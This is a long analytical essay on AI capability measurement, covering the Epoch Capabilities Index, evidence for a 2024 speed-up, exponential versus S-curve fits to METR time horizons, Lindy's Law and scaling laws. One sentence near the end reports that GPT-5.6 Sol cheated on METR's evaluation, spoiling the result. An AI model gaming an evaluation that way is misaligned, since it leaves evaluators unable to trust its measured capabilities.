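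Because benchmarks have different slopes, we also can't get a ratio scale by converting ECI points into odds of success. In chess, a fixed gain in Elo multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in winning odds. But ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so no single factor describes the growth in capability. Even a common factor would describe only success at answering benchmark questions. A model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at software engineering.

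Users' impressions of the models don't confirm the ECI's intervals either. In an analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, so the step to GPT-5 was about 60% larger than the step to GPT-4. Many users felt that the step to GPT-5 was smaller. Ho and colleagues point to the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and to sparse data on early models, while Lewis replies that the intervals don't have to match impressions. Disappointment with GPT-5 was largely due to release timing, so it is weak evidence against the index.

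### Can a scale earn its place by predicting?

We could judge a scale by how well it predicts other results, whether or not its units are real, and the ECI does well by that standard. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula for predicting time horizons from capability to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. Capability as measured by the ECI explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

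This is good evidence that the index measures something beyond the benchmarks that went into it. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the models in the check were randomly selected from the same years as the others. Two quantities that both rise over time also tend to correlate.

Successful prediction can't settle the shape, though. If we replaced every capability C with e^C and rewrote the formulas to take the logarithm first, every prediction would be the same, but steady progress would become exponential. Simplicity doesn't settle it either. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithms of both training compute and the time horizon. On the new scale, both relationships would become power laws, which are just as simple.

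METR's defenders can also argue that its curve is an empirical finding. METR chose tasks of widely varying length and found that models' success fell smoothly as tasks got longer. The choice of tasks didn't guarantee this result, since task length predicts success poorly in some other fields.

That finding connects human time to difficulty. But METR found that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. If a good scale is one that produces a regular relationship, this result favours the logarithm of the horizon, on which the exponential trend is a straight line.

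The fit also has a flaw, because doing better on some tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. Lewis reports that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by about 25% if all its failures on short tasks are changed to passes. The short tasks separate models less sharply than the long ones, but METR fits a single curve to both. Removing the short failures makes that curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

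Thermometers once presented a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers based on them disagree between fixed points such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Physicists eventually got a better scale by refining theory and measurement together. Lewis hopes that AI measurement could improve in the same way, perhaps starting from scaling laws, but sees two obstacles. AI measures differ in their whole shape rather than by small distortions, and they have few comparable fixed points.

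### Is money a better yardstick?

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. Money has a true zero and equal units, so "revenue is growing exponentially" is a meaningful claim that anyone can check. People also understand why a doubling of unemployment matters, whereas an ECI of 300 needs interpretation.

But revenue depends on more than capability. Suppose a developer goes from one million customers who each pay $100 a year to three million who each pay $200 a year later. Revenue has grown sixfold, but two thirds of the new customers might have signed up for last year's model if they had heard of it. Spending per customer could have doubled because the model improved, because customers used the same model more, or because the price rose. Revenue could grow exponentially for years with an unchanged model, just because more people started using it.

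Revenue can also understate progress. The price of processing a million tokens fell elevenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a customer who bought the same amount of text paid far less for a much better model. When customers switch easily, a company with a slightly better model can take most of a rival's business. Its revenue may then track its lead over competitors more closely than its model's capability.

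A commenter on Lewis's essay who likes revenue as a measure pointed out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. That can hardly happen, so revenue growth has to slow whatever the models can do. Revenue would then follow an S-curve, and we would learn little from it about whether capability had levelled off.

Productivity is closer to what most people want to know, but it has moved very differently from the time horizon. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats on the second figure. He also thinks that AI agents have transformed programming, while the horizon curve simply stayed on trend. Products and working habits have to adapt to a model before it changes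 output, and the delay varies.

The most informative price may be what existing customers will pay to move from an old model to a new one while both are on sale. This holds the number of customers fixed and puts a value on the upgrade itself. It would still be only a lower bound on that value, because competition can push the price well below what the upgrade is worth to buyers.

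## Has progress sped up since 2024?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI treats a steeper slope on the index as faster progress, which assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Even if that assumption holds, it is unclear when the rate changed, whether it rose once or has kept rising, and whether the change came from the models or the tests.

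### Two descriptions of the bend

Epoch AI first modelled the change as two straight lines that meet at a bend. It traced the record score over time across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, which gave 17 data points, and then tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the bend falls on 8 April 2024, and the record rises 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it.

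A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC, which penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8, where lower is better. A gap of 5.2 would normally be fairly good evidence for the bent line, but with only 17 points, the standard small-sample correction reduces the gap to about 1.6, which only slightly favours the bent line. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples.

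The 90% intervals are wide. They put the rate at 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it, with the later rate 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The bend could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI's newer description, which uses scores from September 2026, has two lines. One rises 6 points a year and runs through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, each the best of its kind when it came out. The other rises 14 points a year and runs through 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

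In September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate, and it is possible only because the two lines are separate. A continuous line can't jump, so it has to steepen months earlier to reach the same level. This probably explains part of why the first fit puts the bend in April, before any reasoning model was available.

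Reasoning models are unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, however, because non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too. Their record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to Claude 3 Opus's 126.5, then by 11 points the next year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The line of 6 points a year averages over these two very different years. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, but even if its true score was 122, the first year's gain was only 4.5 points.

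### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for acceleration on four measures:

- The ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- A mathematics index that combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and results from MathArena.
- An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

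Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The last column applies when scores are rising.

| Curve | Formula | Constraint | Can it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | | Yes |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | | Yes |
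| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | t₀ > 0 | No |

A flexible curve can match past scores closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on scores it had held back. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors, then added the next observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. This is called expanding-window cross-validation. The main criterion, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff. Six months is long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to allow many tests on a few years of data.

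Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the record into daily values, one of them by using a straight line between successive records so that several releases close together wouldn't look like a burst of progress.

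Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so that measure showed no acceleration.

Several of the other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the split. To test the ranking, Epoch AI dropped single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the data, and ranked the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Too many curves met this rough standard for Epoch AI to establish a precise growth rate. The April test is good evidence that progress was faster after reasoning models arrived, but it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or kept rising.

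The choice of curves also limits what the test could find. Five of the eight can only bend upwards or, at most, flatten into a straight line. None levels off gradually, and only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown, as a sudden change from one steady rate to another. This doesn't undermine the finding of acceleration, because a straight line was also tested, and if progress had been steady it should have predicted best, as it did on WeirdML. But if reasoning models improved quickly at first and more slowly later, the reasoning split would have averaged the two periods into one slope.

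The time horizon is measured on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Two straight lines, the second steeper, therefore mean that the horizon went from one exponential rate to a faster one. The exponential curve in the table would mean double-exponential growth in the horizon itself, but on the ECI it would mean only ordinary exponential growth in the index.

The split between types of model doesn't identify the cause either. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning steps within the same few months. The split also benefits somewhat from hindsight, because the model types determine where it breaks, whereas the piecewise line's breakpoint is estimated from the data.

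### Did the models speed up, or did the tests change?

The first reasoning models came out at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning. If an index draws increasingly on the skills in which models are improving fastest, its slope can rise even though no skill is improving faster than before.

Suppose models gain one unit in general knowledge and three in reasoning every year. An index that weights the two skills equally rises by 2 units a year. If new tests raise the weight on reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 2.8 units a year, which is 40% faster, although neither skill is improving any faster.

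The newer tests also separate models more sharply. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The index corrects for this properly only if all benchmark curves have the same shape, which is doubtful.

METR's suite may have a similar problem, because it combines two sets of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many actions in a row. Because errors compound, a small gain in accuracy per action raises scores on the long tasks far more than on the short ones. If the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones around 2024, steady progress would have looked slow before then and fast afterwards. The ECI and the time horizon would then both show a speed-up in 2024 because of a shared flaw, and their agreement would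 be much weaker evidence that progress had sped up.

The objection is weaker for models released at nearly the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained model as the non-reasoning V3 and released it less than four weeks later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Gradual change in the tests can't explain this 6.6-point gap, though the mix of tests may exaggerate it. On METR's older suite, R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, but those estimates are too imprecise to add much.

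The DeepSeek pair is good evidence that capability jumped when reasoning models arrived, but it is not evidence that progress was faster in the following years. The steeper slope is therefore still open to the objection.

WeirdML doesn't favour either side much. Its results show no bend, which fits the objection, since the shift towards newer and sharper tests doesn't affect a single benchmark with a shallow slope. But Epoch AI has another explanation. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under those limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend easy to miss.

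The mathematics index is a better check on the first part of the objection. It also shows acceleration, and because it covers only one subject, a shift from knowledge tests to reasoning tests can't explain that. The index can't rule out the second part, because MATH Level 5, the oldest of its main tests, has a shallower slope than the newer ones.

Epoch AI narrows the disagreement by cautioning that the three measures that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted these fields, and computers can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

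Progress in mathematics and programming very probably sped up in 2024. The near-doubling of the ECI's slope is a less reliable estimate of how much AI progress in general sped up, because the index contains many tests from the fields that improved fastest. Epoch AI would like to include other fields, but few benchmarks can measure both the weak models of 2023 and today's strong ones.

### Anthropic's index and the spring of 2026

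In spring 2026 some people saw signs of a second acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months later. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results overlap very little, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, according to a set of online notes on Epoch AI. Todd suspects, though outsiders can't check, that Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps, and that mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's version.

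Epoch AI hadn't published a score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote, but outside analysts had estimated it at about 161 on the public scale. The public trend line was at about 159.5 in early April, so this estimate put Mythos Preview close to trend. Todd first presented this as a disagreement between two indices, but a reader pointed out that the analysts had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so there was only one set of evidence.

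Anthropic's recent progress can be described as faster than usual or as close to the overall trend, because the company had been behind. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.6 a score of 155.0, about two points below the trend line for all developers. Anthropic reached 161 two months later, a gain that would take about five months at the usual 14 points a year. That put it only one to two points above the trend line, so much of its acceleration was catching up with the best models.

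The estimate of 161 is also probably a little too high. Todd reports that Anthropic calibrated its scale by assigning 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version, which inflated its later scores. Correcting this would bring Mythos Preview closer to the trend on the public scale. It wouldn't change the finding of six months' progress in two, because rescaling changes all of Anthropic's gains in the same proportion.

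Todd considered four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, new general skills at long tasks, and AI speeding up research. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing model size at that rate. He proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend on the ECI.

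### The latest scores against the trend

The next table compares later scores with Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. The last column gives the range in which Epoch AI expects 90% of new record-setting models to score.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2 to 164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
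| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0 to 168.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160.5 to 168.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166 or 167 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
| Best score in late November 2026 | | 173 | 168.6 | 165.0 to 174.7 |

The two releases after Mythos Preview were slightly above the line, but Epoch AI used both to fit it, so they were likely to be close to it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 didn't set records and were about two points below the line. In August, the index had gone two months without a new record, which might have looked like a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra then brought the record back to the line or slightly above it.

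Until that point, progress seemed to have sped up once and then held steady. The record rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the pace had kept rising after 2024, the second rate should have been clearly higher.

The November score is harder to fit into that picture. At 173, it is more than four points above the line, which wouldn't reach that level until about March 2027. Since GPT-5 scored 150, the record has risen by nearly 18 points a year. The high score also doesn't seem to be limited to one company, as Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

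The November score is still inside Epoch AI's 90% range. Re-estimation may explain part of its excess over the trend line, which uses the September edition of the index. Between two earlier editions, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1, while GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. A new release's first score can also change as more results arrive, because a model needs results on only four benchmarks to receive one. The November score is therefore weak evidence of a second acceleration, and a refitted trend line that includes a few more record-setting models would be much better evidence.

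## Can the data tell an exponential from the start of an S-curve?

An S-curve shows little sign of levelling off until it is well towards its ceiling, so a run of models that fit an exponential doesn't rule out an S-curve. Most of the debate about this has been over METR's time horizon.

### How close the two curves run

Let h be the value on a logistic S-curve at some date, L its ceiling and E the value on the exponential that it follows at first. Then

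1/h = 1/E + 1/L

While E is far below L, the last term is tiny and h is almost the same as E. When E reaches L, h is half of L and the S-curve is at its inflection point. It also follows that the S-curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential always equals the share of the ceiling it has reached. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the shortfall grows like this:

| Time | S-curve's shortfall from the exponential |
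|---|---|
| 28 months before the inflection | 6% |
| 14 months before | 20% |
| 10 months before | 27% |
| At the inflection | 50% |
| 7 months after | 67% |
| 14 months after | 80% |

METR's measurement errors are nearly as large as the gap between the two curves at the inflection. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes, so the low end is 45% below the estimate. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise because the models' results are correlated.

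The bend is also harder to see than the table suggests, because analysts don't know the true exponential and have to fit one to the same data. The bend lowers the fitted growth rate, which hides part of the bend. Suppose 13 models come out seven months apart and lie exactly on an S-curve, with the last one at the inflection point. That model is 50% below the exponential that the S-curve followed at first, but only 28% below the best-fitting one.

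The ceiling itself is even less certain. Suppose earlier models implied that the exponential would reach 240 minutes on the day GPT-5 came out. (The 240 is only for illustration.) The formula then gives a ceiling for each possible value of GPT-5's true horizon:

| GPT-5's true horizon | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 117 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| 171 minutes | 10 hours |
| 214 minutes | 33 hours |
| 230 minutes | 92 hours |
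| 240 minutes or more | none |

All of these values are compatible with METR's interval. The drop from 214 to 171 minutes is 20%, as large as the biggest changes from METR's March 2026 correction. METR notes that the correction affected earlier models less, so such a mistake changes the shape of the trend as well as its level. More models would narrow the range of ceilings, but models from long before the inflection help very little, because the S-curve is only a few percent below the exponential there.

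METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve, warning that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. That goes too far, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits just as well as an exponential. The data can rule out only fairly close ceilings.

### Four shapes that fit the same history

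The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested this on METR's results for individual tasks. It gave each model an ability score, which rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, and modelled ability along four paths over time. The table shows when each path reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding.

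| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit about equally well. The post compared them by leaving out some results, predicting those from the rest and adding up the accuracy of the predictions. The totals differed by at most about six points. This tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record, which is easier than forecasting the results of later models. Epoch AI's test on later scores was closer to real forecasting, but it included no curve that levels off gradually.

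A member of METR's staff replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The post's author then added the older models, which shrank the gap between the four paths to about three points. The older data contain a kink that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well, so they don't help much in choosing between such curves.

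The data are no better at identifying runaway growth. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and his estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption. The power-law fit did favour faster-than-exponential growth over slower growth. This is some evidence that a slowdown had not yet begun, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling can still fit the same points.

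### One S-curve, fitted in minutes

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the best-known case for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). METR's original paper had considered an S-curve and put its inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

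Most of that advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. GPT-4's horizon on the suite they used was 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 173. A 20% miss is about one minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for Codex-Max. The fit squares each error, so the miss on Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much. Predicting 90 seconds for GPT-3, whose measured horizon was nine seconds, would hurt the fit less than missing Codex-Max by 1%.

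The curve therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2025. Ge and colleagues don't state its ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before the inflection date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. The curve has to be very steep to rise from about 100 minutes at the inflection to Codex-Max's 173 minutes by November. Extending it back to March 2023 gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute.

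METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a twofold error counts the same for every model. This suits the data better than minutes, because METR's uncertainty is roughly a factor of two at any horizon length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the exponential in minutes is an unfair comparison, because it wasn't fitted on that scale. The choice of logarithms or minutes may also explain much of their disagreement with METR over the inflection date.

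### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason progress could look exponential and still be about to flatten. They think capability comes from separate technologies whose effects multiply, each following its own S-curve. Their theorem covers the simplest case, a product of identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points.

Long before its inflection, each S-curve grows exponentially at the same rate, and in a product these growth rates add up. After its inflection, a component's growth soon drops to nearly zero, so the total rate falls by one component's share. Suppose three components together double capability every seven months:

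| Components still growing | Doubling time of the product |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months |
| 2 | 10.5 months |
| 1 | 21 months |
| 0 | no further doubling |

The number of components is fixed, so the plateau at the end follows from the setup. A new component would raise the growth rate again.

METR's series has done the opposite so far, since its doubling time is shorter for the years since 2024 than for the whole period since 2019. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can accommodate this, because it differs from the one in the theorem:

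horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

The constants c and g come from the data. "Base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that don't reason, which makes the bracket equal to 1. Reasoning therefore adds no growth until models can reason, but can add a lot after that. On this account, base capability grew exponentially as developers scaled up data and model size, and reasoning became the main source of growth as those gains faded.

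When both components follow S-curves, the estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. By the first date, base capability had reached half its ceiling and could at most double, so nearly all later growth had to come from reasoning. The reasoning date is extremely uncertain because it falls more than six months after the last model in the data, and only about half of the 15 models are reasoning models.

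Ge and colleagues also tried other shapes for the two components. The average squared error was 204 with S-curves, 512 with flexible curves and 2,875 with exponentials. They take this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible within their model. But METR's plain exponential, which is the two-part exponential with g set to zero, had an error of 340. If both had been fitted to the same target, the two-part version couldn't have done worse. Its error was eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks and only afterwards measured the errors in minutes. We can't learn much about the shape of progress from these errors.

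They acknowledge most of these limits. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their two-part models have more parameters than METR's. They say that validating the assumption that components multiply still needs substantial work, and that using two components is a simplification. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say their goal is to show that a plateau is plausible too. But their titles became bolder. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the 2026 version as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and in its abstract they maintain that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term.

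### How the forecasts did

Seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the paper didn't include. That estimate, from the same task suite, was well above the single S-curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. It counts against the curve but doesn't rule it out, because the interval around the estimate started at 110 minutes. METR writes in its note on the limits of time horizons that the true value could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and 3.5 hours is almost exactly the ceiling.

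METR measured the next models on its newer suite, so the next table raises the S-curve's ceiling from 200 to 310 minutes. This 55% increase is the largest that the new suite gave any model, which favors the S-curve. The two exponential forecasts start from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new suite and use METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2024.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
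|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve, with raised ceiling | at most 5.2 hours | at most 5.2 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 hours | 24 hours |
| METR's measurement | about 12 hours (5 to 66) | at least 16 hours |

Opus 4.6's estimate is more than twice the raised ceiling, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above that ceiling. Mythos Preview's estimate is three times the ceiling. METR's estimates are imprecise for horizons this long, but an error that large in the same direction for both models is unlikely, so the horizon didn't level off at three to five hours.

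The seven-month exponential's forecasts were also too low. Its forecast of 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6 is within that model's wide interval, but Mythos Preview scored at least 1.9 times its forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described relying too heavily on the old trend. In January 2026 she calculated that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In case progress had sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, whereas the old trend, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, would have reached that only in July. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either.

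The 89-day trend came closest, but this is weak support for it. METR had calculated the trend in January from data that included Opus 4.5, so its forecast covers only a few months.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026, so it underestimated the two Claude models by about as much as the exponential did. The two-part model has reasoning at half its ceiling in June 2026 and base capability nearly flat, so the horizon could at most roughly double from there. If the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives the June level, the overall ceiling is around 20 hours on the new suite. A clear result above that ceiling would have counted against the two-part model, but METR's suite became unreliable above 16 hours. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which was nearly the ideal time, but Sol cheated, making the result useless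 for choosing between the curves.

METR found in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau since the summer, but only for the kinds of task that improved. Naam reports slower growth on real research tasks at OpenAI, but his comparison of June with October can't show whether the cause is an S-curve or a slower exponential.

Even a very long horizon might not rule out the idea of multiplied S-curves, because its supporters could say that another component had arrived. Ge and colleagues accept that their forecast holds only if there is no new breakthrough comparable to reasoning, and they leave others to judge whether one will come. The idea is testable only if someone specifies in advance what counts as a new component. Otherwise it can explain any result after the fact, including steady exponential growth.

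### S-curves that forecasters called too early

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, replies to the argument that AI progress must flatten because every exponential eventually does. He accepts the premise. An epidemic slows when few people are left to infect. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. He objects that none of this shows when AI progress will flatten, and that forecasters tend to expect the flattening to begin at the time of their analysis.

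He gives three examples. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. In a series of official forecasts, yearly additions of solar power stopped growing, but the actual additions grew each year as before. The third example, which he ranks first, is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

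The examples show that people can call an S-curve too early, but not that this is the more common mistake, because Alexander picked them for being wrong in that direction. A fair count would also include the people who expected airspeed records to keep rising. It is fair to call the single S-curve from Ge and colleagues a failed forecast, though they had said they weren't trying to produce a rigorous one.

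Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will slow is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict the turning point before the curve bends. He argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop before some particular level should offer a similar model that includes data centre growth and algorithmic progress, or explain why they reject the default for a trend that nobody understands.

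### How long does an unexplained trend last?

He proposes Lindy's Law as the default, by which a trend of unknown cause lasts about as long again as it already has, because we probably aren't seeing it at a special moment. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt in the next hour, but one that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

In its simplest form, the rule gives a trend that has lasted a years a chance of

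s / (a + s)

of ending within the next s years. For the second geyser this is 60 / (10 + 60), or 86%. When s equals a, the chance is 50%, so "as long again" is the median. (The average is infinite under this formula, because a few trends last an extremely long time.)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. The chance of its ending within two years is then 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%. The result depends heavily on when the clock starts:

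| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024, the bend in the ECI | 2.1 years | 49% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander's wording supports the later dates. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change, and the speed-up Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived is such a change. It is reasonable to count from 2019 when asking whether AI will keep improving at all. But the recent rate, such as a doubling of METR's horizon every three or four months, has only about two years of history, so by Alexander's rule it has roughly an even chance of lasting another two.

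But a change of rate can also be a speed-up. The trend from 2019 sped up after about five years, which would count as its end under Lindy's Law. The rule also applies only to processes we know nothing about, and Alexander says forecasters know a fair amount about data centres and their construction costs. People who have studied the inputs think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. If they are right, an early slowdown is less likely than the 50% chance we get from the 2024 bend.

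## How much does ten times more training compute buy?

Alexander meant his rule for trends that nobody understands. Researchers understand training compute better, because they have measured its effect closely enough to write formulas for it. In the best-known formula, ten times more compute cuts a language model's error at predicting text by about 11%. It is much harder to say how lower error translates into useful ability.

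### The first scaling law

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave that token a probability of 5%, and a loss of 2.67 means 7%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as nothing else held the models back, the loss followed a power law:

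loss = (k / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent was 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data.

Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is the 11% cut. A hundred times more cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same proportion however large the model already is, so this formula never levels off. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, but they wrote that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

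### A floor under the loss

Nobody can be sure whether "she ordered a cup of" continues with "tea" or "coffee", so even a perfect model would have some loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added this floor to the formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, the second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. The fit used more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters.

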